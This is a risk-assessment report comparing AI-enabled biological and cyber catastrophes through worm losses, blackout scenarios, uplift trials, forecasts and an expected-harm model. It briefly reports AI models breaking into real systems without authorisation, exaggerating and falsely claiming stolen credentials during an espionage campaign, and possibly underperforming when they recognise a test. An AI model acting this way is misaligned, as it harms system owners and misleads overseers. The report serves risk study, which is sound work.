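Halstead and Righetti estimate that the WannaCry worm cost $1 billion to $4 billion and the NotPetya worm $3 billion to $10 billion, and they lean towards the top of the NotPetya range. For NotPetya, they rely mostly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up the losses that eight companies outside Ukraine had reported, about $1.8 billion. Crosignani and colleagues then compared those companies' customers with similar firms that the worm had not affected, and found another $7.3 billion in lost revenue.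 The total could be too high, since rivals may have picked up some of the lost sales. It could also be too low, because it leaves out governments and every Ukrainian company, and about three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. Nobody has shown that either worm killed anyone, although WannaCry disrupted hospitals in England.

Older worms may have cost more. Tom Johansmeyer's *Surprising stats* lists 21 attacks since 1998 that hit many companies at once and cost at least $800 million each. The largest are MyDoom in 2004, at $67 billion, and SoBig in 2003, at $65 billion. Halstead and Righetti distrust these older figures, many of which come from consultancies that did not publish their methods. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for SoBig ran from $500 million to $30 billion. Where sources disagree, Johansmeyer uses the higher number, because he wants to show that even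 then the total is modest, at about $310 billion over 25 years.

He concludes that cyber catastrophes are "more bark than bite". In 2017 two states launched destructive worms in succession, and the combined loss was about a fifth of the damage from Hurricane Ida in 2021. This is a fair answer to people who talk as if cyber doomsday were imminent. But he treats 2017 as a typical bad year, and WannaCry, one of the two worms, might have done far more harm without the flaw that let one researcher stop it.

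Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of the WannaCry and NotPetya worms could have done about $100 billion of damage. Each worm infected hundreds of thousands of machines, while ILOVEYOU infected 50 million within ten days in 2000. At NotPetya's cost of roughly $17,000 per infection, a worm would need to infect about six million machines to do $100 billion of damage. Better security since 2017 may have made it harder to infect that many.

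### What it would take to black out a country

Computer worms mostly destroy data. To kill people on a large scale, a cyberattack would have to reach physical systems, and the usual example is the American power grid. In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (Centre for the Governance of AI, July 2026), Matthew van der Merwe sets the threshold for a catastrophic attack at $100 billion of economic damage. He estimates that reaching that would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week.

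His estimate implies a loss of roughly $140 per person per day, more than half of what the average American produces in a day. At that rate, a week-long blackout in a city of five million would cost about $5 billion. To reach $100 billion, an attacker would have to cut power to much of the country and stop engineers from restoring it.

Van der Merwe considers two ways to attack a power grid. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could trigger a cascading blackout and then prolong it. He finds no single technical obstacle to either. The main difficulty is organisational, because attackers would have to combine many different skills and coordinate attacks on dozens or even hundreds of targets. The most capable states may already be able to do this, but the prospect of retaliation deters them outside an active conflict.

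Recorded attacks on power grids have been far smaller than the hypothetical blackout, by about four orders of magnitude (a factor of ten thousand) according to van der Merwe. In December 2015, attackers cut power to hundreds of thousands of Ukrainian homes for six hours (Allianz Commercial, 2026). If that was a quarter of a million homes with two or three people in each, the attack caused about 150,000 person-days without power. A blackout affecting 100 million people for a week would cause 700 million, more than four thousand times as many. That is close to van der Merwe's figure, given how rough the inputs are.

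Later cyberattacks have fallen far short of collapsing a whole grid. The Industroyer malware that Russia used against Ukraine's grid caused local blackouts lasting hours. UC Santa Cruz (2024) describes these as far less catastrophic than a system-wide collapse, because operators could fix the problem locally and reconnect. Missiles and drones did much more damage, bringing the Ukrainian grid close to collapse by late 2022. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the United States had avoided any large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026, although a senior energy official said the threat was growing. *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece, reports that Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for several days in the summer of 2026. It calls this the most successful known attack of its kind, but the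 plant was apparently minor and the damage small.

Estimated losses are higher in other scenarios. The insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge imagined hackers cutting power to 93 million people in 15 north-eastern states and Washington, D.C., as Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* describes. Losses ranged from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. The attackers target power generators, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and damaged machinery probably takes longer to restore than a grid that has only shut itself down. But the exercise estimates what a successful attack would cost insurers, and offers little evidence that anyone could carry one out.

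A long blackout would also kill people. Hospitals run out of fuel for their generators, water pumps stop, and people who depend on medical devices at home are in immediate danger. Hurricanes give some idea of how many would die. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, also uses them to question the fear that a blackout would end in widespread riots. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, parts of Puerto Rico had no power for most of a year, and the official toll is 2,975 deaths out of a population of about 3.3 million, or 0.09%. If 100 million people suffered the same death rate, about 90,000 would die.

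That estimate is probably too high for a one-week blackout, since Maria also devastated the island and caused months of disruption. It could be too low for a very long blackout over half a continent, because Puerto Rico could get help from the mainland.

### Whether a society gets a second attempt

Defenders of biological priority can also argue that a pandemic is irreversible. Companies suffer cyberattacks often, and after each one, someone repairs the flaw, other companies copy the repair, and the next attacker needs a new idea. A developer whose cyber safeguards are too loose will probably see a string of moderate losses and can then tighten the safeguards. With biological safeguards, the first clear sign that they were too loose might be the pandemic itself, and they have to work the first time because nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading. Amodei makes a similar point about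 the motive to kill as many people as possible, which he thinks "only has to materialize once" even if it is extremely rare.

The claim about cyber has good historical support. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Halstead and Righetti explain that security then improved, and that the major attacks since have come from states. In Johansmeyer's data, about 93% of the losses from large attacks date from 1998 to 2008. Inflated early estimates probably exaggerate the fall in losses, but they would not explain why individual hackers stopped releasing worms of that size.

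AI could make those lessons less useful. WannaCry depended on one flaw, so patching that flaw protected a computer. In Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026), the security expert Gary McGraw says that an AI-driven worm can look for any flaw in each machine it reaches, and that even small open-weight models are now good enough to run one. Scientific American describes a prototype that researchers built in an isolated virtual environment. The researchers warn that the risk is enormous because drinking water, food, energy and health care all depend on networked computers.

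A worm like this would be harder to stop than WannaCry, and it weakens the idea that only biological harm can spread by itself. ILOVEYOU showed that a worm can spread widely even if its author has few resources. But an infected computer is a much smaller loss than a dead person. Its owner can disconnect it, wipe it and restore the files from a backup, if there is one. To kill people, the worm has to disable something they need to stay alive and keep it disabled long enough. An AI-driven worm also needs computing power to run its model, which may limit where it can spread.

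The claim that a pandemic allows no second attempt is literally true only if the pandemic ends civilisation or the species, which is the part of the biological case that rests on conjecture. Societies got a second attempt after 1918 and after COVID-19. A pandemic that killed 20 million people would leave billions who could learn from it, improve their defences and make developers tighten their safeguards.

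For anything less severe, the argument from irreversibility is that deaths can't be undone and that we would learn from a pandemic only after millions had died. Both points are true, but the death toll already includes those deaths. If we rank biology first because a pandemic would kill millions, and then give it extra weight because those deaths are irreversible, we count them twice. Irreversibility also doesn't set biology apart, since deaths in a blackout are just as permanent.

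Cyber harm usually comes as many separate incidents, which leaves time to notice and react, while a pandemic might come all at once. This is a good reason to put biological safeguards in place early. It is a weaker reason for the next team to work on biology once those safeguards exist.

### What limits a pandemic

Critics of the severity claim can argue that extreme deadliness and easy spread tend not to go together, because a disease that quickly kills or disables people gives them less time to infect others. This is a reasonable objection to the scenario of a plague that spreads easily and kills everyone. It is a much weaker objection to a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic, which showed that a pandemic that severe is biologically possible.

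Public-health responses can limit how much harm a pandemic does. In 2003, health authorities stopped SARS after fewer than 800 deaths, mostly by finding and isolating infected people. A contagious agent can therefore cause anything from a contained outbreak to a global disaster, depending partly on how fast people react. A very deadly disease would also frighten many people into staying at home, which would slow its spread.

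COVID-19 gives some support to Amodei's doubt that society could respond fast enough, since it killed around 15 million people in two years despite lockdowns and new vaccines. If fear keeps nurses, lorry drivers and power engineers at home, a pandemic could also cause some of the failures that people associate with a cyberattack. Lockdowns, vaccines and people's fear of infection make the worst outcomes less likely, but they don't rule out tens of millions of deaths.

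### How large the gap is

| | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Worst event since 1900 | Influenza from 1918, about 50 million deaths | Probably a worm, at $10 billion or more, with no confirmed deaths |
| Severe case by extrapolation | The same share of today's population, about 230 million deaths | Long blackout for 100 million people, about 90,000 deaths |
| Worst case by conjecture | Destruction of all life on Earth | A war that an attack sets off, with no agreed figure |

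On the extrapolated figures, the pandemic would kill about 2,500 times as many people as the blackout. That probably overstates the gap, because medicine has improved since 1918. A pandemic as deadly as COVID-19's first two years would kill about 170 times as many people as the blackout. If the blackout were ten times as deadly as estimated here, a pandemic on the scale of 1918 would still kill about 250 times as many people. Biology's worst case therefore seems to be roughly a hundred to a few thousand times as deadly.

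The gap in economic damage is smaller. In January 2022, the International Monetary Fund projected that COVID-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. That is more than a hundred times the damage in van der Merwe's blackout, but only about fourteen times the $1 trillion in the harshest Lloyd's scenario.

If one nuclear power blacked out another's electric grid and the victim retaliated, the resulting war could kill as many people as any pandemic. Fear of escalation keeps states from trying it, according to GovAI, and preventing such a war is mostly up to governments. A developer's misuse team would do more to stop attackers with fewer resources. Van der Merwe thinks an AI system able to help those attackers cause a $100 billion blackout would likely already pose more serious risks in other domains.

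So the first premise of the case for biological priority holds, although the evidence suggests that the biological worst case is hundreds or thousands of times worse, not almost infinitely worse as talk of extinction implies. The first premise of the cyber critique can also hold. In their survey of experts, Saeri and colleagues counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in damage as catastrophic, and a bad enough worm or blackout would meet the second threshold. But calling both worst cases catastrophic obscures how much worse the biological one is.

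## How likely AI-enabled attacks are, and how well that is known

The worst plausible pandemic would kill hundreds or thousands of times as many people as the worst plausible cyberattack. That gap would matter little if the pandemic were thousands of times less likely. The case for putting biological risk first therefore also depends on its second premise, that AI materially raises the chance of such a pandemic. The cyber critique depends just as much on its claim that AI-enabled cyber harm is more likely and will come sooner. There are no known AI-enabled biological attacks to count, so the evidence on biology comes from experiments with volunteers and surveys of experts. The evidence on cyber includes experiments as well as AI-enabled attacks that have harmed people.

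### Beginners in a laboratory

By early 2025, AI models did better than most specialists on written biology tests. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But written tests do not measure whether an untrained person with a chatbot could do the laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a working laboratory to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a virus common in gene therapy instead of a dangerous one. About half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the best models that Anthropic,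 Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or gave them instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The core sequence had three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

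The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, which just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a model they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have somewhat reduced beginners' chances of success or more than doubled them.

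The trial cannot show that AI gives beginners no uplift, although many people have since cited it for that claim. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results do make a very large effect unlikely, at least for beginners using those models.

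The reasons for failure help predict what better models will do. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. But Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why Didn't LLMs Uplift Novices in the Lab?*, a later analysis of the participants' chats by SecureBio and RAND that Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises, also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. If the only obstacle were a lack of hands-on practice, better chatbots might not help much. The wrong advice makes the trial less reassuring, because developers can correct it and have been doing so quickly.

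However, the trial left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and never asked anyone to carry out the whole project.

### Computer work and trained users

AI helps much more with work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four sets that the experts had tried.

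These participants used much the same generation of models as those in the laboratory trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. So the difference between a fourfold gain and an uncertain 1.4-fold one probably reflects the kind of work more than the quality of the AI. The models also did better alone than when beginners used them. Hindustan Times reports that on SecureBio's virology test, experts averaged 22% and beginners with AI 28%, while the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%.

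Anthropic has run trials of a third kind, in which people write a plan for laboratory work and graders score it. Anterola and colleagues report that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just under the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The next model, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. These three results can't establish a trend in either direction. Anterola and colleagues warn that the samples were small, that Anthropic gave no margins of error, and that a model that recognises a test may underperform on it.

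All the controlled trials described so far, except the one with Opus 4.6, used models from 2025. Newer models are stronger, but the evidence about them is less direct. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in spring 2026, graders found no plan that seemed likely to work and had benefited much from the model. By June, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In an outside review of the company's risk finding for Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as over the threshold for known weapons, though this doesn't mean that anyone has observed a beginner building one.

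Laboratory barriers may also be weakening. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that combine biology with programming, shows leading models matching or beating human experts. In a separate check, a smaller OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. Using a robot reduces the need for manual skill. Most beginners don't have such a robot, but trained biologists might.

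Trained users may be the greater concern. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that calls the laboratory evidence mixed, suggests that people with university-level biology may gain more from AI than beginners do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with such people, or repeated the trial on beginners with 2026 models.

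### Why biological attacks are rare

The likelihood of an AI-enabled biological attack depends on whether anyone wants to carry one out, as well as on whether AI helps. David Manheim, who works on long-term risks, told Transformer that there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to commit it. Of those who do, few have the skill to build a virus and, if Olvera is right, few would want a weapon they can't aim.

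In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera also argues that an attacker needs the skill to succeed at every step in turn. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1%, so improving the odds at a few steps still leaves the overall chance very low.

Her arithmetic is right, but AI could still make successful attacks much more common. Suppose it raises the chance of success at three of the seven steps from 50% to 90%, while the other four stay at 50%. The chance of completing all seven then rises from about 0.8% to about 4.6%. An individual attacker would still fail about 95% of the time, but if the number of attempts stayed the same, nearly six times as many would succeed.

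Multiplying the probabilities of steps in this way can also make success look less likely than it is. Anterola and colleagues note that there are several ways around some obstacles. An attacker who can try two independent routes, each with a 50% chance of working, has a 75% chance of getting past the obstacle. People who are skilled at one step also tend to be skilled at the next, so those who complete the first few are more likely than average to complete the rest.

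Righetti reaches a similar ratio by a different method. In his influenza example, he estimates that uplift to an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates, together with help in planning an attack, might raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%.

On motive, Amodei is right that one attacker is enough to cause the harm, but the probability of an attack still depends on how many people would try. If nine in ten would-be mass killers prefer a bomb, the biological risk is a tenth of what it would be if they all chose a biological weapon. Olvera's argument about purpose is therefore a good reason to lower the estimate, but not to zero, because a few people do want to kill indiscriminately and don't need a weapon they can aim.

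The reply to the argument about skill is that the obstacles can change. In an earlier explanation of why it singled out biology, Anthropic wrote that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and widely available equipment may have lowered material barriers that used to work as a passive defence. Anterola and colleagues accept that the physical stages are still the bottleneck, but treat this as temporary and in need of monitoring.

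There are also signs that malicious actors are trying to use AI for dangerous biological research. In June 2026 Anthropic said it had "reason for concern about well-resourced malicious actors attempting to gain uplift" for such research, according to HLTH (2026), a health-industry organisation. In September it disclosed suspicious requests about pathogens. This evidence is hard to quantify because a student, a safety tester and a would-be killer may all type the same question, and outsiders cannot check how Anthropic told them apart. Making a suspicious request is also far short of building a weapon. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a bioweapons project on its own, obtained biological materials or released a pathogen.

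### Putting a probability on it

The most direct estimates come from a 2025 survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI abilities and safeguards would change it.

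The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the median expert's baseline estimate as 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell back to 0.4% if, in addition, suppliers had to screen orders for synthetic DNA and developers kept the models proprietary and protected them against attempts to get round their refusals. Because the 0.4% figure combines these safeguards, it doesn't show how much a developer's own filters would achieve alone.

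A yearly chance of 0.3% comes to about 3% over a decade, and 1.5% comes to about 14%. If the experts are right, the second premise holds by a wide margin, at least in a world without safeguards.

Later forecasts were less alarming. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. The group with the best forecasting records was the most accurate, but it still expected AI to double the success rate.

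The same people gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

The later forecasts stayed near the old baseline even though models now match teams of top virologists on the test, which was one of the conditions the experts attached to the earlier 1.5%. Part of the explanation may be that the two surveys asked different people. The later group may also have assumed that safeguards would be in place, in which case their 0.3% agrees well with the earlier 0.4%. Or people may overreact when an interviewer asks them to imagine an impressive AI and then give a probability. The published medians are not enough to distinguish between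 these explanations.

The later survey's 0.2% includes accidental releases as well as attacks, so even that figure overstates the risk that a developer's misuse team could affect.

So the second premise has modest support. AI already helps with planning and analysis, and it probably raises the chance of a catastrophic attack. Estimates of the increase range from barely noticeable to fivefold or more, and nobody has yet demonstrated a large effect in hands-on laboratory work.

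### What models can do on a simulated network

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Every run starts with the same initial access to the network. Anterola and colleagues collected the results, some from the developers' own reports.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
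|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o had a tenth of the others' computing budget, so its score is not strictly comparable. Even so, no model released before 2026 completed the attack, and by April two had. Ten runs are too few to estimate the success rates precisely: two successes in ten are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 56%, and six in ten with about 26% to 88%. Performance also improved by up to 59% when testers raised the budget tenfold, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails on this budget might succeed on a larger one.

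No biological test comes close to the tests on AISI's network, where a model carries out a whole attack by itself and testers can repeat the attack as often as their budget allows. In the laboratory trial, people attempted separate parts of a simplified project and mostly failed at them.

The results may not hold outside a test. Anterola and colleagues call the network the best public proxy but say it doesn't directly measure how often real attacks would succeed. Every run starts with the attacker already inside the network, so the test leaves out the work of breaking in. Anterola and colleagues also cite a project in which AI agents found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. That is impressive, but finding a flaw in published code is different from breaking into a well-defended company and staying there.

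RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of 157 human attackers at several skill levels, half of them using AI, between September 2025 and January 2026. It found limited evidence of uplift. The models included o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025, so the result is compatible with the table above. In both fields, trials with 2025 models found less uplift for people than the models' own scores might suggest. The cyber evidence became much stronger in 2026 because models began to complete attacks on their own.

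Anterola and colleagues leave defenders' use of AI out of their estimate of cyber harm. They concede that defensive AI is probably most mature against phishing and common malware, which account for most of the harm they calculate. An estimate that counts the attacks AI makes possible but doesn't subtract those it stops will overstate the danger.

### What has already happened

The best-known case of deliberate misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a handful of decisions. The attackers got into a small number of their targets.

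This is strong evidence that AI-enabled attacks have already happened, but weaker evidence that they work well. Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Some security researchers complained that the company published too little technical detail for others to check its account. A developer also has mixed incentives, since reporting a formidable AI attacker advertises its product as well as warning about it.

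The break-ins of summer 2026, at Hugging Face and elsewhere, should be counted separately from AI-enabled crimes because they had a different cause. The models acted without authorisation, and no criminal or spy had asked them to break in.

The summer's incidents are still relevant to misuse because they show that models can get into systems that real companies run, not only simulated ones. This is evidence about the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is a separate factor from the number of attempts in the formula for expected harm. The incidents provide no information about how many criminals will try, or whether developers' filters would stop them.

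The critic is right that AI-enabled theft, fraud and espionage are more likely than an AI-enabled pandemic. These harms have already occurred and such a pandemic has not, and no sensible estimate for 2027 would put their probabilities close together. But nobody has carried out a cyberattack, with or without AI, that blacked out 100 million people for a week, and the evidence above gives no yearly probability for one. A critic who argues that cyber's worst case is catastrophic therefore can't assign it the probability of the common harms.

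### Estimates that data can correct

Anterola and colleagues explain why the two fields are hard to compare. For cyber, all three factors in their formula have some connection to things people can count. Investigators publish breach reports, researchers keep databases of software flaws, and AISI records how far models get. The FBI's internet crime centre received 859,532 complaints in 2024. If an estimate of the number of attacks is ten times too high, these records will eventually show it.

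There have been effectively no sophisticated modern biological attacks, so nobody has observed how often a complete one succeeds, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can estimate how likely a given attacker would be to get past each stage, and careful interviewers can make those estimates more consistent, but there are no outcomes to check them against. Anterola and colleagues decline to give even illustrative numbers for the attempts per year or the harm per attack.

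Their cyber estimates are also weakly supported. They chose most of the inputs themselves and adjusted the baseline figures for each kind of attack so that the sum matched an outside estimate of total damage. Cyber has the advantage that better data could replace those guesses, but it hasn't yet.

The contrast also depends on the type of cyber harm. Ransomware and fraud produce thousands of cases a year, but there are none of a national blackout caused by a cyberattack, so estimates of its probability rest on expert judgement, much as estimates for a pandemic do. How well a probability is known depends more on how often the harm occurs than on whether it is biological or cyber, and most of biology's expected harm comes from rare events.

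### Whether thin evidence favours discounting

A director who distrusts speculation might, with some reason, give biology less weight because so little evidence supports the estimates. If advocacy groups have incentives to dwell on worst cases, as Olvera thinks, it makes sense to discount their estimates. The laboratory trial shows why, since specialists expected AI to help far more than it did.

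No known attack has started a pandemic in the eighty years since the Second World War, which is weak evidence that the yearly risk is low. If the chance had been 0.3% a year, the probability of eighty years without such an attack would be about 79%, compared with about 30% if it had been 1.5% a year. The record therefore favours the lower figure by less than three to one, and nearly all of it dates from before anyone had a capable AI model.

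But uncertainty alone is no reason to treat a risk as smaller. In the first round of Parry and colleagues' survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. Suppose the director finds 0.005% and 1% equally believable. The average is about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure and a hundred times the lower one. The director should act on roughly that average unless there is a specific reason to trust the higher estimate less. The same reasoning applies to a catastrophic cyberattack, so a critic cannot discount biological risk for thin evidence without also discounting the risk of a national blackout.

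More study would help if it could change the estimates enough to matter. The laboratory trial changed them a little, and respondents' answers moved closer together afterwards. Parry and colleagues also asked what people would conclude if a future trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. The median estimate of the chance of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Even a fivefold uplift would only about double the estimate, mostly because a beginner who can do the core tasks would still have much left to do before causing an outbreak. The director would probably learn more from a trial of biology graduates using current models, because graduates are closer to the lone attacker in Righetti's estimate and have more of the skills that the beginners lacked.

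## Expected harm in a common unit

Biological attacks could do more harm than cyberattacks but are less likely. To compare the two risks, a director has to measure both harms in the same unit. Expected harm per year is the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. AI's contribution is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it.

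Suppose criminals try to extort 1,000 hospitals a year, succeed 10% of the time and do $1 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI lets them make 1,200 attempts and raises their success rate to 12%, the expected harm rises to $144 million, so AI adds $44 million a year. The number of attempts and the success rate each rise by 20%, but expected harm rises by 44% because the two are multiplied.

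The subtraction matters because baseline harm differs so much between the two fields. Cybercrime would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year even if no developer released another model, and a developer's safeguards can only affect the harm its models add.

This section uses four attempts to fill in this formula, one for biology and three for cyber. They were not designed to be compared with one another, which accounts for much of the difficulty in comparing them.

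### A model of lone attackers

Righetti models one kind of biological attack, in which up to five people with no terrorist organisation or state directing them build a virus and start an epidemic. He splits the formula into six factors and adds up the first four over three groups of people:

$$\text{deaths per year} = \Big( \sum_{\text{groups}} A \times L \times O \times R \Big) \times E \times D$$

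A is the number of people who could afford the equipment, which costs between $10,000 and $100,000. Righetti estimates that these people include 150,000 worldwide with a PhD in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering ("graduates" below), and 200 million others.

L is the share of each group who could build a known virus about as difficult to make as influenza, given a working laboratory and nobody trying to stop them. The experts he interviewed disagreed strongly, with some thinking that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle outside their own specialty and others that most novices could manage with online help. He estimates L at 20% for the PhDs (90% interval 5% to 50%) and 1% for the graduates (0.1% to 4%).

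These figures depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti assumes, based on past terrorist plots and a survey, that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort doubles, so only 8% of those who put in a month would last a year. Most of the graduates who would succeed without AI belong to that persistent minority. AI would change the total much only if it helped people who give up after three to six months.

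O is the share who would also succeed outside the laboratory, where they have to obtain materials and avoid the police. Righetti estimates it by looking at other crimes. In one database, 10 of 48 lone plotters who wanted a biological agent acquired one, while 18 of 23 famous heists succeeded. He adjusts the graduates' rate upwards because anyone who has mastered the laboratory work is probably more competent than the average terrorist. His report gives the result as 50% in the text but 26% or 33% in the tables. Using 50% would nearly double the chance of an epidemic in his AI scenario.

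R is the share of capable people who would try in a given year, and it has the weakest evidence of the six. Righetti puts it at 0.3 per million for the PhDs and 0.03 per million for the graduates, and his intervals run from a tenth of each figure to ten times as much. He judges that over thirty years, about two people with science degrees might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one. Public records may also miss many attempts. They show roughly one ricin case every three years in the United States, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

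E is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. Righetti gives a 40% chance that at least one known design could do this, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that the virus then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. D is the number of deaths if the virus spreads. He bases D on natural epidemics and uses a mean of 2.5 million, with a 90% interval from 100,000 to 10 million.

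### What AI changes in the model

Righetti's main scenario assumes that AI passes two tests. In the first, a laboratory trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of graduates to build an influenza virus within three months. In the second, graduates use AI to plan an attack, and judges from the national security field give the plans an average of 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

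| | Biology PhDs | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford it (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could build the virus (L) | 20%, or 40% with AI | 1%, or 11% with AI | 0.1%, or 1% with AI |
| Would succeed outside the laboratory (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03, or 0.06 with AI | 0.01, or 0.02 with AI |

With these changes, the number of people who could carry out the work rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). Righetti values each death at about $8.75 million, so preventing the additional 12,000 deaths a year would be worth roughly $100 billion.

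At the central values, PhDs account for about three quarters of attacks without AI. With AI, about 60% come from graduates, who are far more numerous. The estimated increase therefore depends on AI greatly helping people without advanced training, but the one published laboratory trial with beginners found no clear gain.

It also depends on the last row of the table, where Righetti assumes that the share of graduates and others who would try doubles, because an easier weapon may attract more people. That's plausible, but nobody has measured it. If the share stayed the same, the chance of an epidemic would rise to only about 0.7%, so the assumption accounts for nearly half of the increase.

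Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were lower than Righetti's, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. That increase in deaths is half of Righetti's, or about $50 billion at his price. The reviewers had read his draft before they answered, so their broad agreement with him isn't independent evidence. They also differed so much from each other that some of their 90% intervals did not overlap.

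In a second scenario, AI also helps find a new virus that is more likely to spread and kills 10 million people on average. Expected deaths then reach 52,000 a year, and the increase amounts to about $440 billion in harm.

### Why the factors do not multiply to the result

A 1.05% chance of 2.5 million deaths comes to about 26,000 expected deaths a year, but Righetti reports 14,000. Without AI, the same calculation gives 3,750, while Righetti reports 2,000.

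The likely explanation is that he combines a mean with medians. His results come from 100,000 simulations, each drawing a value for every factor from its range, and the 14,000 is the median result. The 2.5 million is a mean, which a few enormous epidemics pull up. If the death toll follows a lognormal distribution (a common choice for quantities that vary by factors of ten) with his 90% interval, the median is one million deaths and the mean is about 2.7 million. Multiplying 1.05% by the median gives 10,500 deaths, which is closer to his 14,000.

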